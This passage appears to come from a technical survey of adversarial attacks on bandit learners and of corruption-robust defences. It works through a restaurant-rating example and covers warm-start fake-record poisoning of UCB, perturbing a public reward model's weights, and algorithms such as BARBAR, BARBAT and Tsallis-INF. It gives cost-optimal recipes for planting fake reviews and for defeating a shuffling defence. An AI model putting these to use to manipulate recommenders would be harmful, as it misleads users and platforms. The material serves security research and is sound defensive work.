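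The solution is easy to work out by hand when only one competitor matters. Suppose the target has $m_K$ records, the competitor has $m_i$, and the target has to gain $D$ on the competitor. The smallest attack raises every target reward by $Dm_i/(m_i+m_K)$ and lowers every competitor reward by $Dm_K/(m_i+m_K)$, so the rewards of the arm with fewer records change more.

Suppose ε-greedy has collected 680, 245 and 74 ratings for the three restaurants, with averages of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5. Ignoring the small margin, the attacker raises each rating of restaurant 3 by 0.27, about one star, and lowers each rating of restaurant 1 by 0.03. Restaurants 1 and 3 then both average 0.77, and restaurant 2 needs no change. This attack mostly raises the target's ratings, whereas the attacks on running learners only lower competitors' ratings. It also turns five-star ratings into invalid six-star ones. Requiring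 all ratings to be valid would add only linear constraints, so the problem would be no harder to solve, although for UCB it might have no solution if a competitor had few records and a large bonus.

UCB would choose restaurant 3 in round 1,000 without any attack, since restaurant 3 already has the highest index in this log. UCB keeps its indices nearly level, so a tiny change is usually enough to decide the next pull. This probably explains why UCB had the lowest attack cost in Liu and Shroff's experiment, which ran 1,000 trials with five arms, 1,000 stored rewards per trial and a target worse than every other arm. Every attack succeeded. The attack cost, as a share of the same measure applied to the original rewards, stayed below 2 percent for UCB, 5 percent for Thompson sampling and 10 percent for ε-greedy.

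But success here means only that the learner pulls the target next, with high probability. If the website doesn't update again until the following night, it may recommend the target for a day. But if the learner updates after every rating, a single three-star rating puts restaurant 3 back behind restaurant 1.

### Planting records in a warm start

In *Beyond Reward Suppression*, Zeng and colleagues seek a longer-lasting effect. They want UCB never to pull a competitor after the attack, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The learner begins with a small log of genuine ratings. Before deployment, the attacker reads this log and adds fake records, all with valid values. The attacker also knows the learner's algorithm and the horizon $T$, which counts all records in the log, fake and genuine, as well as the later pulls. The attacker can do nothing after deployment, so all later feedback is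 genuine. The attack cost is the number of fake records.

Another aim of this work is to explain a mismatch between theory and practice. The attacks on running learners lower the competitors' ratings, whereas real sellers mostly buy praise for themselves. On Amazon, for example, researchers have found sellers who recruit reviewers through private Facebook groups and refund their purchases in exchange for five-star reviews.

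Fake praise for the target loses its effect as genuine ratings arrive. Suppose one star counts as 0 and five stars as 1, almost every real customer of the target restaurant leaves one star, and the owner plants 1,000 five-star ratings. The restaurant's average is about 0.5 after 1,000 genuine ratings and about 0.01 after 99,000. A fake one-star rating for a competitor doesn't lose its effect this way, but it affects only that competitor, while a fake five-star rating for the target helps it against every competitor.

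### The cheapest mix

Suppose the target's true mean is $r_{\min}$, the lowest possible reward, and the attacker wants to keep its average at least $\rho$ above $r_{\min}$ until round $T$. Let $R = r_{\max} - r_{\min}$. If the attacker plants $n_K$ fake records with reward $r_{\max}$ and the target then receives about $T$ genuine rewards, its average is about $n_KR/(n_K+T)$ above $r_{\min}$. For small $\rho$, the attacker needs about $T\rho/R$ fake records.

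The competitors' averages are close to the floor after the attack, but their bonuses also have to be smaller than $\rho$. By the floor argument from earlier, each competitor then needs about $9\sigma^2\log T/\rho^2$ records. With a small genuine log, nearly all of these have to be fake. The total is

$$\frac{T\rho}{R} + \frac{9\sigma^2(K-1)\log T}{\rho^2} .$$

Raising $\rho$ makes the first term larger and the second smaller. Setting the derivative to zero gives

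$$\rho^* = \left(\frac{18R\sigma^2(K-1)\log T}{T}\right)^{1/3} .$$

At this height, the first term is exactly twice the second, so the attacker spends two thirds of the fake records on praise for the target and one third on all the competitors together. The total is

$$\Lambda_T = \frac{3}{2}\cdot\frac{T\rho^*}{R},$$

which is of order $T^{2/3}(K\log T)^{1/3}$. This is sublinear, so the attack counts as successful, but sublinear doesn't mean cheap. For ten arms, $\sigma = 0.5$ and ratings from 0 to 1, the formulas give:

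| Horizon | Height $\rho^*$ | Top ratings for the target | Bottom ratings per competitor | Total | Share of horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.167 | 16,700 | 930 | 25,100 | 25% |
| 1 million | 0.082 | 82,400 | 4,580 | 124,000 | 12% |
| 10 million | 0.040 | 403,000 | 22,400 | 604,000 | 6% |
| 1 billion | 0.009 | 9.4 million | 524,000 | 14.1 million | 1.4% |

The published attack rounds up the number of fake records and allows for the genuine ratings already in the log. With five genuine ratings per arm and competing arms averaging 0.7, it plants about 127,000 fake records before a run of a million rounds.

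The attack also stops working if the app runs well past the planned horizon, because genuine ratings keep lowering the target's average until UCB returns to the competitors. The number of fake records needed grows like $T^{2/3}$, so doubling it extends the attack to a little less than three times the horizon.

### Why UCB can't be steered for less

Zeng and colleagues prove that, when the target's mean is close enough to the floor, no other set of valid records does better to leading order. They consider the final round, in which UCB pulls the target. Let the target's index in that round be $\rho$ above the floor, and let $M$ be the total number of fake records for the competitors.

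1. By then the target has nearly $T$ genuine ratings, so its $n_K$ fake ones can lift its average by at most about $n_KR/T$. Its own bonus is too small to matter, so $\rho$ is at most about $n_KR/T$.
2. By the floor argument, a competitor's index can stay below the target's only if its bonus is at most $\rho$. That requires $M$ to be at least about $9\sigma^2(K-1)\log T/\rho^2$.
3. Combining the two gives

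$$n_K^2 M \;\ge\; \frac{9\sigma^2(K-1)T^2\log T}{R^2} = \frac{4}{27}\Lambda_T^3 .$$

For a fixed total number of records, $n_K^2M$ is largest when $n_K = 2M$, where it equals $4/27$ of the total cubed. The total must therefore be at least about $\Lambda_T$, and only attacks with $n_K/M$ close to 2 can reach that minimum.

Including some fake records that favor the target matters more than the exact split. By the same inequality, dividing the records evenly between the target and its competitors raises the minimum by only 6 percent. Using just a tenth of them on the target raises it to 2.5 times $\Lambda_T$. Zeng and colleagues also show that an attacker who tolerates up to order $\Lambda_T$ pulls of the competitors must still use a constant fraction of the records on the target to keep the total number of records at that order.

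### Better targets cost far less

A target with a higher true mean needs less praise, or none. Here is what an attacker who knew the target's mean would have to plant for a million rounds, with the same ten arms:

| Target's true mean | Top ratings for the target | Bottom ratings for the nine competitors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82,400 | 41,200 | 124,000 |
| 0.05 | 32,400 | 41,200 | 73,600 |
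| 0.1 | 0 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1,120 | 1,120 |

Once the target's mean exceeds $r_{\min} + \rho^*$, its genuine ratings keep it high enough, so the attacker only has to lower the competitors. This takes on the order of $K\log T/(\mu_K - r_{\min})^2$ fake ratings, which is the familiar order $K\log T$ if the mean is a fixed distance above $r_{\min}$. The attack also lasts much longer for the same effort, because doubling the number of bottom ratings roughly squares the horizon.

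The published attack often misses this saving because it doesn't assume that the attacker knows the target's mean. It uses a cautious estimate, the target's average in the genuine log minus $2\beta$. With ten arms, $\delta = 0.05$ and five genuine ratings, $2\beta$ is 1.97, almost twice the width of the rating scale. The estimate is therefore $r_{\min}$ for every target, and the attacker plants about 90,000 top ratings even for a restaurant with a true mean of 0.5. A restaurant with that average would need about 200 genuine ratings in the log before the rule left out the top ratings. An owner who knows from their own customers that the restaurant is mediocre could ignore the rule and plant about 1,100 bottom ratings instead.

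### Other learners

The same construction works against Thompson sampling, because the spread of its draws shrinks with the number of records just as UCB's bonus does. The 2:1 split stays the same, but in this example the allowance for unlucky draws is larger than UCB's bonus, which raises the leading cost from 124,000 to about 161,000.

ε-greedy explores on a fixed schedule, and extra records don't make it explore less. Say each competitor gets at most $B$ exploratory pulls. To keep its average below $\rho$ even if all of those bring top ratings, the attacker needs about $RB/\rho$ bottom ratings. This falls only as $1/\rho$, so the cheapest attack splits the records evenly between the target and the competitors. The total is about $2\sqrt{T(K-1)B}$.

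If the exploration probability is $\min\{1, K/t\}$, $B$ is 26 for ten arms and a million rounds, and the attack takes about 31,000 records, a quarter of the number for UCB. With a hundred times as much exploration, the attack takes about 178,000. The ε-greedy result assumes that the attacker wrote every record in the log. Zeng and colleagues also give a general bound for the suppression-bounded learners of the previous section.

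### Tests on film ratings

Zeng and colleagues tested the attack on the MovieLens data, counting ratings of four stars or more as 1 and lower ratings as 0. The target was the film *Glitter*, which got 11 good ratings out of 669, a mean of 0.016. The competitors were the films with the most ratings, and each film had five genuine ratings in the log. With the attack, UCB chose *Glitter* in every round after deployment, in every repetition and for every horizon and number of arms tested.

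The comparison attacker watched the running learner and overwrote the reward of every film except the target with 0. With ten films and a million rounds, UCB still chose other films in nearly half of the rounds, and the attacker had to overwrite a reward in each of them. This agrees with the share of about 48 percent expected from the floor argument. But if the target's mean reward were 0.5, the same attacker would need to overwrite only about 1,100 rewards, while the published warm-start attack would still plant about 127,000 records.

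Zeng and colleagues also simulated the observation-free attack by Xu and colleagues, whose planned number of false rounds is proportional to $K\log T/(\mu_K-r_{\min})^2$. That number exceeds the horizon as the target's mean $\mu_K$ approaches the floor $r_{\min}$, whereas the warm-start attack still works with the mean exactly at the floor. In further runs with longer horizons, the cost of the warm-start attack approached $\Lambda_T$ and the target's share approached two thirds, as the theory predicts.

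### Almost the whole log is fake

The cost bounds assume that the number of genuine ratings per arm stays fixed as the horizon grows. In the test with ten films, the log held 50 genuine ratings and more than 100,000 fake ones. A company uses a warm start because it has useful past data, so a log that is more than 99.9 percent fake is an odd starting point. The learner uses the log anyway because, as Zeng and colleagues acknowledge, it treats every record in it as genuine.

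A larger genuine log makes a competitor's average harder to move, but it also reduces the competitor's bonus, which helps the attacker. The first effect is stronger in the restaurant example. If every competitor already had 1,000 genuine ratings with an average of 0.7, the published rule would require planting about 15,000 bottom ratings for each, instead of 4,100. The total for a million rounds would rise from 127,000 to about 224,000. Zeng and colleagues leave the best attack on a large log as an open question.

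### Altering the model that scores the feedback

In some systems, a model turns the feedback into a number. For example, researchers comparing image generators can treat each generator as an arm. Each pull produces an image, and a *reward model*, often a neural network with publicly available weights, scores the image. To save money, the researchers may run the bandit on stored images instead of generating new ones.

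*Efficient Adversarial Attacks on High-Dimensional Offline Bandits* (Hosseini, Najafi and Soleymani Baghshah, 2026) studies an attacker who can read the stored images but can't change them or interfere with the learner. The attacker downloads the reward model, changes its weights slightly and gets the learner to use the altered version, so the attack doesn't require any fake records.

In the simplest case, $d$ numbers describe each image, and the score is a weighted sum of them, $w\cdot x$. The attacker replaces $w$ with $w + v$ and wants $v$ to be as short as possible. UCB makes no random choices, and the order of the stored images is fixed, so the attacker can simulate the whole run in advance. For UCB to prefer arm $i$ to arm $j$ in round $t$, the change must satisfy

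$$(w+v)\cdot(\bar x_i - \bar x_j) \;>\; \sqrt{2\log t}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{N_j}} - \frac{1}{\sqrt{N_i}}\right),$$

where $\bar x_i$ is the average description of the images seen so far from arm $i$. This is linear in $v$, so the attacker again faces a convex problem of the kind that Liu and Shroff solved.

Dictating every pull takes $(T-K)(K-1)$ such constraints. Hosseini and colleagues give a much faster method that simulates the run and adds a constraint only when UCB is about to choose the best arm. In their simulations, the number of constraints this method added grew roughly like $\log T$.

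### Why more dimensions make the attack easier

A run of $T$ rounds uses at most $T$ stored images. If each image's description has at least $T$ numbers, and no description is a linear combination of the others, the attacker can choose $v$ to give each image any score and so control the whole run.

The required change also shrinks as $d$ grows. If the numbers in a description are independent with variance 1, the description has length about $\sqrt d$, so a small $v$ in the right direction changes its score a lot. Changing the scores of 100 images by 1 each takes a $v$ of length about 0.33 when $d$ is 1,000, and about 0.03 when $d$ is 100,000. For comparison, $w$ has length 1 in the paper's theory, and the best arm's expected score is 1 higher than the others'.

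Hosseini and colleagues state a stricter condition, $d > (T-K)(K-1)$, and bound the length of $v$ by a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{T^3\log T\,\log d}{Kd}} .$$

Their proofs treat all the constraints as linearly independent. This can't be true with three or more arms and a long run, because the constraints outnumber the images they come from. The argument from individual images avoids this problem and gives the same dependence on $d$. The bound is also loose. For three arms and 100 rounds, it drops below 1 only when $d$ exceeds about 26 million.

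This attack exploits chance features of the stored images more than real differences between the generators. In the example with $d = 1{,}000$, a $v$ of length 0.33 can shift a generator's expected score on new images by at most 0.33, because the average description has length 1 in the theory. The best generator would still score highest on new images, although the learner would get the stored ones wrong.

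### Tests on real reward models

A very wide neural network's score is nearly linear in its weights when the weights change only slightly. Hosseini and colleagues used this approximation in their attack. On artificial data with 100 rounds, the attack always succeeded when the hidden layer had more than 750 units.

They then attacked two public reward models. One rates how attractive an image is, and the other rates how well it matches its prompt. The arms were five image generators, with 100 stored images from each generator for each of 30 prompts. The attacker changed only a small part of the weights. For about 80 percent of the prompts, the success rate was between 90 and 100 percent. The paper doesn't define this rate precisely, but in a separate test it was about 25 percent with no attack, so it may be the share of rounds in which the learner avoids the best arm. Random changes to the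 weights, whatever their size, left the success rate near 25 percent, so the attack depends on the direction of the change.

Hosseini and colleagues defend against the attack by shuffling part of the stored data before the run, because the attacker's constraints depend on the order of the images. Shuffling the first half substantially reduced the success rate. But an attacker who expects this could lower the scores of all the stored images from the best generator, so that their order would make no difference. With 100 such images and 100,000 dimensions, this would take a $v$ of length only about 0.03 for each point of reduction in the scores. Newly generated images would be a stronger defence, but they would remove the saving that made stored images attractive.

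The attack also succeeded every time against two bandit algorithms designed to tolerate false rewards, with changes of length 0.2 to 0.3. Those algorithms assume a limit on either the total corruption or the share of false rewards. An altered reward model stays within neither limit, since it can change every score. With descriptions like those in the theory, a $v$ of length 0.3 shifts a typical score by about 0.24, or about 240 in total over 1,000 rounds.

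## What can a learner guarantee when total corruption is limited?

Most algorithms built to tolerate false rewards assume that the attacker's changes to the rewards total at most $C$ over the whole run. This attacker is weaker than one who can alter the reward model, and a learner can keep its regret growing gradually with $C$ instead of jumping to order $T$. The rate of growth depends on whether the learner knows $C$ and whether the attacker sees each pull before changing the reward.

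### What the budget counts

Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme introduced the corruption model in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (2018), with click fraud and fake reviews in mind. Their adversary chooses the altered rewards $\tilde r_{t,i}$ knowing every arm's genuine reward $r_{t,i}$ and the learner's probability of pulling each arm, but not which arm the learner pulls.

The budget charges the adversary for the largest change in each round, even if the learner pulls a different arm:

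$$C = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_i|\tilde r_{t,i} - r_{t,i}| .$$

In the attack model, Wang and colleagues charge only for the change to the pulled arm, $C = \sum_t|\tilde r_{t,a_t} - r_{t,a_t}|$.

Suppose a learner recommends restaurant 1 in one round out of a hundred, chosen at random, and an attacker wants all of its recorded ratings to be zero. Under the attack model, each falsified rating uses 0.8 units of budget on average. Under the corruption model, the adversary has to falsify the restaurant's rating in all hundred rounds to be sure of affecting the one that is recorded, which uses 80 units. Only learners that randomise get this protection. UCB's next pull is predictable, so a given budget is equally effective against UCB under either model.

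Papers also differ in how they measure regret. Lykouris and colleagues measure it on the altered rewards. That makes sense when a disruption changes the true value of an option for a while, but not when the altered rewards are fake reviews. If an attacker lowers the average ratings of restaurants 1 and 2 to 0.4, a learner that always recommends restaurant 3 has no regret on the altered ratings, even though its users lose 0.3 per meal. Exp3's regret bound of order $\sqrt T$, which holds for any amount of corruption, is also measured on the altered rewards. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, argue that true rewards are the right measure for click fraud and fake reviews. Switching measures changes the regret by at most order $C$.

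### Why regret of order C is unavoidable

No learner can guarantee regret below order $C$ on true rewards, even if it knows $C$. Suppose an app has only restaurants 1 and 3, and every rating is either one star or five. An adversary who turns three eighths of restaurant 1's five-star ratings into one-star ratings lowers its mean from 0.8 to 0.5, the same as restaurant 3's, so the learner can only guess which is better. This uses 0.3 units of corruption per round on average, so the adversary can continue for about $C/0.3$ rounds. Each guess loses 0.15 on average, which makes the expected loss $C/2$. This loss doesn't depend on the gap between the true means, because a smaller gap can be hidden for more rounds but each wrong guess loses less.

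When regret is measured on the altered rewards, the lower bound applies only to learners that do well on uncorrupted data. Lykouris and colleagues prove that if a learner's regret is at most of order $\log T/\Delta$ without corruption, then for some $C$ between two small powers of $T$ an adversary can cause regret of order $C$ with constant probability. Such a learner pulls the worse of two arms so rarely that there must be a long stretch with only a few such pulls. The adversary corrupts the rounds before that stretch to make the best arm look like the worse one, so the learner rarely pulls the best arm during the stretch.

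### A learner that knows the budget

If the learner knows $C$, it can simply allow for it. False rewards with a total change of $C$ can move an average of $N$ rewards by at most $C/N$, so Lykouris and colleagues add $C/N$ to the margin of error. They do this for *active arm elimination*, which pulls all arms in rotation and drops an arm for good once its average, plus its margin of error, is below another arm's average minus that arm's margin. The same allowance works for UCB, whose index becomes

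$$\hat\mu_i + 3\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_i}} + \frac{C}{N_i} .$$

An attacker within the budget can't push the best arm's index below that arm's true mean unless the noise alone would have done so. Each worse arm is pulled at most on the order of $C/\Delta_i$ extra times, and each extra pull adds $\Delta_i$ to the regret. The extra regret is therefore at most of order $C$ per arm, or $KC$ over all $K$ arms.

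In the three-restaurant example, the allowance can add little regret compared with the regret it prevents. Over a million rounds with no attack, the rough formula gives UCB a regret of about 410. An allowance of $C = 200$ raises this to about 1,050, and an attacker who stays within that limit can raise it to at most about 1,600. Without the allowance, an attacker who overwrites ratings with a total corruption of 186 makes UCB choose restaurant 3 almost every time, and the regret is close to 300,000. With the allowance, the attacker has to overwrite about 690 ratings each for restaurants 1 and 2 to keep UCB away from them, which takes a total corruption of about 1,040.

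The allowance slows learning even when nobody attacks, and the learner has to choose it in advance. If $C$ is 50,000, the allowance is larger than the whole rating scale until an arm has 50,000 ratings.

### Layered elimination

Lykouris and colleagues wanted a learner that doesn't need to know $C$. Ordinary active arm elimination is even more fragile than UCB, because an adversary who corrupts the first few hundred rewards can make it drop the best arm permanently. They solve this by running many copies of it at different speeds.

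The learner runs two copies, using the slow one with probability $1/C$ in each round and the fast one otherwise. The adversary doesn't know which copy will act, so the slow copy receives about $1/C$ of the corruption, a total of about 1. Lykouris and colleagues show that, with probability $1-\delta$, it receives no more than $\log(1/\delta) + 3$ while it is still exploring. A slightly wider margin of error absorbs that. Whenever the slow copy drops an arm, the fast copy drops it too. If the fast copy has no arms left, the learner pulls one that the slow copy still has.

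To cover every possible $C$, the full algorithm runs about $\log_2 T$ copies, called layers. It uses layer $\ell$ with probability $2^{-\ell}$ and gives the small remaining probability to layer 1. An arm dropped by one layer disappears from all faster layers. Whatever $C$ turns out to be, the layer with $2^\ell$ just above it receives little corruption and eventually corrects the faster ones. With probability $1-\delta$, the regret is at most of order

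$$\sum_{i:\Delta_i>0}\frac{KC\log(KT/\delta) + \log T}{\Delta_i}\,\log(KT/\delta) .$$

The correction can take a long time. With a million rounds, the algorithm uses 20 layers. If $C$ is 100, the first trustworthy layer is layer 7, which acts once every 128 rounds and receives a total corruption of about 0.8. With the published margins and $\delta = 0.05$, layer 7 needs about 1,250 ratings of each restaurant to drop restaurant 3, which takes nearly half a million rounds. Until then, faster layers that have wrongly dropped restaurants 1 and 2 can keep recommending restaurant 3. This delay is why the bound multiplies $C$ by $1/\Delta_i$.

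### BARBAR

Gupta and colleagues replaced the layers with a single learner that never drops an arm. They called it BARBAR, for "Bandit Algorithm with Robustness: Bad Arms get Recourse". It works in epochs, and before each epoch it has an estimated gap $\hat\Delta_i$ for every arm, initially 1. In epoch $m$ it does the following:

1. It plans $n_i = \lambda/\hat\Delta_i^2$ pulls of each arm, where $\lambda = 1024\log(8K\log_2T/\delta)$. The length of the epoch is $N_m = \sum_i n_i$.
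2. In each round of the epoch, it pulls arm $i$ with probability $n_i/N_m$.
3. At the end, it divides each arm's total reward in this epoch by the planned number of pulls, which gives an estimate $\hat r_i$.
4. It takes $\hat r_* = \max_i\{\hat r_i - \hat\Delta_i/16\}$ as a cautious estimate of the best mean, and sets each new gap to $\max\{2^{-m},\, \hat r_* - \hat r_i\}$.

The minimum of $2^{-m}$ prevents the learner from trusting very small gaps too early. Here are the planned pulls for the three restaurants when nobody interferes and every estimate equals the true mean, in multiples of $\lambda$:

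| Epoch | Restaurant 1 | Restaurant 2 | Restaurant 3 | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 16 | 16 | 13.8 | 46 |
| 4 | 64 | 64 | 12.4 | 140 |
| 5 | 256 | 118 | 11.7 | 385 |
| 6 | 1,024 | 108 | 11.4 | 1,144 |

The best restaurant's pulls quadruple each epoch, while the others' settle near $\lambda/\Delta_i^2$, or $100\lambda$ for restaurant 2 and $11\lambda$ for restaurant 3. Each epoch therefore adds a roughly constant amount of regret, and there are at most $\log_2T$ epochs.

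Random pulls protect the rarely pulled arms. If corruption in epoch $m$ adds up to $C_m$, Gupta and colleagues show that, with high probability, every estimate satisfies

$$|\hat r_i - \mu_i| \le \frac{2C_m}{N_m} + \frac{\hat\Delta_i}{16} .$$

The corruption term depends on the length of the epoch, not on how many times the learner pulled the arm. The estimated reward of a rarely pulled arm is no easier to distort than that of a frequently pulled one, because the learner is usually pulling another arm when the adversary changes the rarely pulled arm's reward.

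The learner also discards ratings from earlier epochs. Suppose the adversary sets every rating of restaurant 1 to zero throughout epoch 4. It has to do so in all $140\lambda$ rounds, which takes about $112\lambda$ of corruption. The restaurant's estimated gap rises to 0.69, but the learner still plans $2.1\lambda$ pulls of it in epoch 5. Those ratings are genuine, and the new estimate uses no earlier ones, so restaurant 1 is ranked first again in epoch 6. The attack adds about $40\lambda$ to the regret of those two epochs, roughly a third of the corruption used. UCB would have kept the false ratings in its average for the rest of the run.

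Gupta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, BARBAR's regret is of order

$$KC + \sum_{i:\Delta_i>0}\frac{\log T}{\Delta_i}\log\left(\frac{K}{\delta}\log T\right) .$$

The corruption now adds to the regret instead of multiplying it. The factor $K$ reflects a real weakness of the algorithm. In the paper's example, the best arm always pays 1 and the others pay 0. An adversary who sets the best arm's rewards to 0 throughout one long epoch makes all $K$ arms look equally good. In the next epoch, the learner pulls each arm as often as it would have pulled the best one, so that epoch becomes about $K$ times as long as it should be, and almost all of the extra pulls earn nothing.

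The factor $K$ disappears if the learner knows the smallest gap, the best arm's mean or $C$. It also disappears if all the corruption comes early, even if the learner doesn't know when it ends. The learner can then restart active arm elimination each time the round number doubles. The attack that controls only the first 500 rounds would fail against this learner, which would discard every false rating when it restarts at round 512.

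### Removing the factor K

In *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits*, Hu and Chen (2025) removed the factor without extra knowledge. Their algorithm, BARBAT, fixes the length of each epoch in advance at about $K\lambda_m4^{m-1}$, so the adversary can't lengthen it. The arms that looked worse in the previous epoch get their planned pulls as before, and the arm that looked best gets the remaining pulls.

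This means trusting the leader more, which is risky if the leader is false. But to put an arm with gap $\Delta_i$ in front, the adversary must spend an amount proportional to $\Delta_iN_m$. The learner then loses at most $\Delta_i$ in each round of the next epoch on that arm, and that epoch is at most 14/3 times as long. The loss is therefore a constant multiple of the corruption, however many arms there are. BARBAT's $\lambda_m$ grows slowly from epoch to epoch, so it doesn't need to know $T$ either. Its expected regret is of order

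$$C + \sum_{i:\Delta_i>0}\frac{\log T\,\log(KT)}{\Delta_i} + \frac{K\log(1/\Delta)\log(K/\Delta)}{\Delta},$$

where $\Delta$ is the smallest positive gap. Hu and Chen note that a 2024 algorithm for groups of cooperating learners had also used fixed epochs and reached $C + K\log^2T/\Delta$, which is worse when most gaps are much larger than the smallest one.

Hu and Chen also adapt BARBAT to learners that process feedback only in batches, such as a site that updates every night. Corruption does more damage when there are few batches, because a misled learner can't correct itself until the next batch ends. They prove that with $M$ batches on a fixed schedule, regret is at least of order $T^{1/M}(K + C^{1-1/M})$. With five batches, ten arms, a million rounds and $C = 100$, this expression is about 790, nearly eight times $C$. Their algorithm doesn't quite match this bound when there are few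 batches.

All these guarantees leave out large constant factors. For three restaurants and $\delta = 0.05$, BARBAR's $\lambda$ is about 9,400, and it is still in epoch 4 after a million rounds. By then, without any attack, BARBAR has lost about 104,000, BARBAT about 74,000 and UCB about 410. A learner that chose restaurants at random, which no false rating can influence, would have lost 133,000. BARBAR's loss per round falls to about 0.0009 at a billion rounds. The large constants make the proofs easier, and a designer could probably use much smaller ones, but the published guarantee wouldn't cover them.

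### Tsallis-INF

Another family of algorithms starts from the adversarial bandit problem, in which an opponent may set every reward, and then improves the result on honest data. The best known is Tsallis-INF, by Zimmert and Seldin. Like Exp3, it estimates every arm's total reward by dividing each reward it receives by the probability of that pull. If arm $i$'s estimated total is $L_i$ behind the leader's, it pulls the arm in round $t$ with a probability of roughly

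$$\frac{4}{(\eta_tL_i)^2}, \qquad \eta_t = \frac{2}{\sqrt t} .$$

Without corruption, $L_i$ grows like $\Delta_i t$, so the probability of pulling arm $i$ falls like $1/(\Delta_i^2 t)$. Summing this over $T$ rounds gives about $\log T/\Delta_i^2$ expected pulls, the same order as UCB.

Dividing by the probability also limits the damage from corruption. If the adversary changes an arm's reward by 1 in a round where the learner pulls that arm with probability $p$, the estimate changes by $1/p$ if the learner pulls the arm and not at all otherwise, so the expected change is 1. A budget of $C$ can therefore move an arm's estimated total by about $C$ in expectation. Genuine rewards offset this after about $C/\Delta_i$ rounds, over which the learner loses about $C$.

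Hu and Chen list the regret of Tsallis-INF as order $C + \sum_i\log T/\Delta_i$, a logarithmic factor better than BARBAT's. Papers on this family of algorithms usually measure regret differently, and the $C$ in this bound includes the regret added by converting to true means. The original analysis assumes a single best arm, but Jin, Liu and Luo later removed that assumption. Hu and Chen object that these algorithms must solve an optimisation problem in every round and are hard to adapt to batches or to many cooperating learners. The first objection is weak for a plain bandit, where the problem reduces to finding one number that makes the probabilities add up to 1, but it matters more when the learner picks a set of arms at once. For an ordinary recommender that receives one rating at a time, Tsallis-INF looks like the better choice.

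### When the attacker sees the pull

None of this protection holds if the attacker sees which arm the learner pulls before deciding whether to corrupt the reward. An attacker who waits until Tsallis-INF pulls an arm that had a 0.01 probability of being chosen can shift that arm's estimate by 100 with 1 unit of corruption. Against BARBAR, such an attacker can falsify all $11\lambda$ ratings of a rarely pulled arm without changing any others.

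Wang and colleagues studied what a learner can still guarantee. If the learner knows $C$, it can use wider margins of error to achieve regret of order $\frac{K}{\Delta}\log T + KC$. The allowance described above works unchanged because it requires no assumption about what the attacker sees.

Here the factor $K$ is unavoidable. Suppose one of ten arms always gives a reward of 1, the others give 0, and the attacker replaces the good arm's reward with 0 each time the learner pulls it. With $C = 100$, the attacker can do this 100 times. All ten arms look the same until the learner has pulled the good one 101 times, so it has to try them all. If each arm is equally likely to be the good one, the learner makes at least 455 worthless pulls on average. In the corruption model, the adversary would have to zero the good arm in every round, so its budget would run out after 100 rounds, during which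 the learner would lose at most 100.

If the learner doesn't know $C$, Wang and colleagues' best additive guarantee is of order $\sqrt{KT} + KC^2$, up to logarithmic factors. Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, had found the same pattern for arms that share features, where the extra term is linear in $C$ if the learner knows it and quadratic if not. The table compares the terms that depend on $C$ for a million rounds and ten arms, with nine gaps of 0.1. It ignores constants and logarithms.

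| Learner | Attacker sees the pull | Learner knows $C$ | Term | $C=100$ | $C=316$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layered elimination | No | No | $KC\sum_i1/\Delta_i$ | 90,000 | 284,000 |
| BARBAR | No | No | $KC$ | 1,000 | 3,160 |
| BARBAT, Tsallis-INF | No | No | $C$ | 100 | 316 |
| Wider margins of error | Yes | Yes | $KC$ | 1,000 | 3,160 |
| Wang and colleagues' bound | Yes | No | $KC^2$ | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |

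At $C = 316$, the quadratic term reaches the number of rounds, and the guarantee becomes empty because no learner can lose more than 1 per round. Below that point, the quadratic term overstates the regret. A simple way to get the bound is to run the learner for known $C$ with a guess of $\sqrt{T/K}$, which here is 316. If the true $C$ is smaller, the regret is of order $\sqrt{KT} + K\sqrt{T/K}$, or about 6,300, and this bound is the same for a budget of 100 as for a budget of zero. If the true $C$ is larger, $KC^2$ exceeds $T$ and the bound holds trivially, so the learner can fail completely at some point above 316.

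### Why UCB is so cheap to attack

A short argument explains why ignorance of $C$ costs so much in the attack model. Suppose that, on honest data, a learner has regret $R$ on a problem in which one arm is better than the other $K-1$ by $\Delta$. At least one of the worse arms then gets no more than $R/((K-1)\Delta)$ pulls on average. Now change the problem so that this arm is really the best, by $\Delta$. Each time the learner pulls it, the attacker lowers its reward by $2\Delta$ on average, so that it looks as bad as before. The learner can't tell the two problems apart and neglects the best arm for the rest of the run, losing about $\Delta T$. The whole attack costs about

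$$2\Delta\cdot\frac{R}{(K-1)\Delta} = \frac{2R}{K-1} .$$

The better a learner does on uncorrupted data, the less corruption an attacker needs to mislead it. UCB's regret is of order $\log T$, so an attacker needs a corruption budget of only order $\log T$, even with valid rewards. Zuo's attack needs only order $\sqrt{\log T}$ because its changes can be of any size. A learner with regret of $\sqrt{KT}$, which is 3,160 for ten arms and a million rounds, can withstand much more, but an attacker with a budget of around 700 can still mislead it. That is of the same order as 316, the budget at which the upper bound no longer guarantees anything, so no learner that performs this well on uncorrupted data can withstand much more corruption.

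The attacks that need little corruption therefore don't contradict the guarantees. The argument doesn't apply to a learner that knows $C$ and explores enough to outlast the budget, though its regret on honest data then grows with $C$. It also doesn't apply to BARBAR and Tsallis-INF, because the adversary in the corruption model would have to lower the neglected arm's reward in every round, which takes about $2\Delta T$ of total corruption. These two algorithms can therefore combine nearly logarithmic regret with tolerance of a large unknown $C$, which no learner can do if the attacker sees the pulls.

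Wider margins also work for Thompson sampling. If the learner centres arm $i$'s draw on $\hat\mu_i + C/N_i$ instead of $\hat\mu_i$, no attacker within the budget can push the centre below the average of the arm's genuine rewards. The learner then needs order $C/\Delta_i$ extra pulls of a worse arm, as it does under UCB.

### Smoothed responses

*Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* presents two defences that draw on behavioural economics, where a smoothed response means choosing better options more often instead of always choosing the best one. Both guarantee a *competitive ratio* arbitrarily close to 1, which means that the learner earns nearly as much total reward as it would by always playing the best arm.

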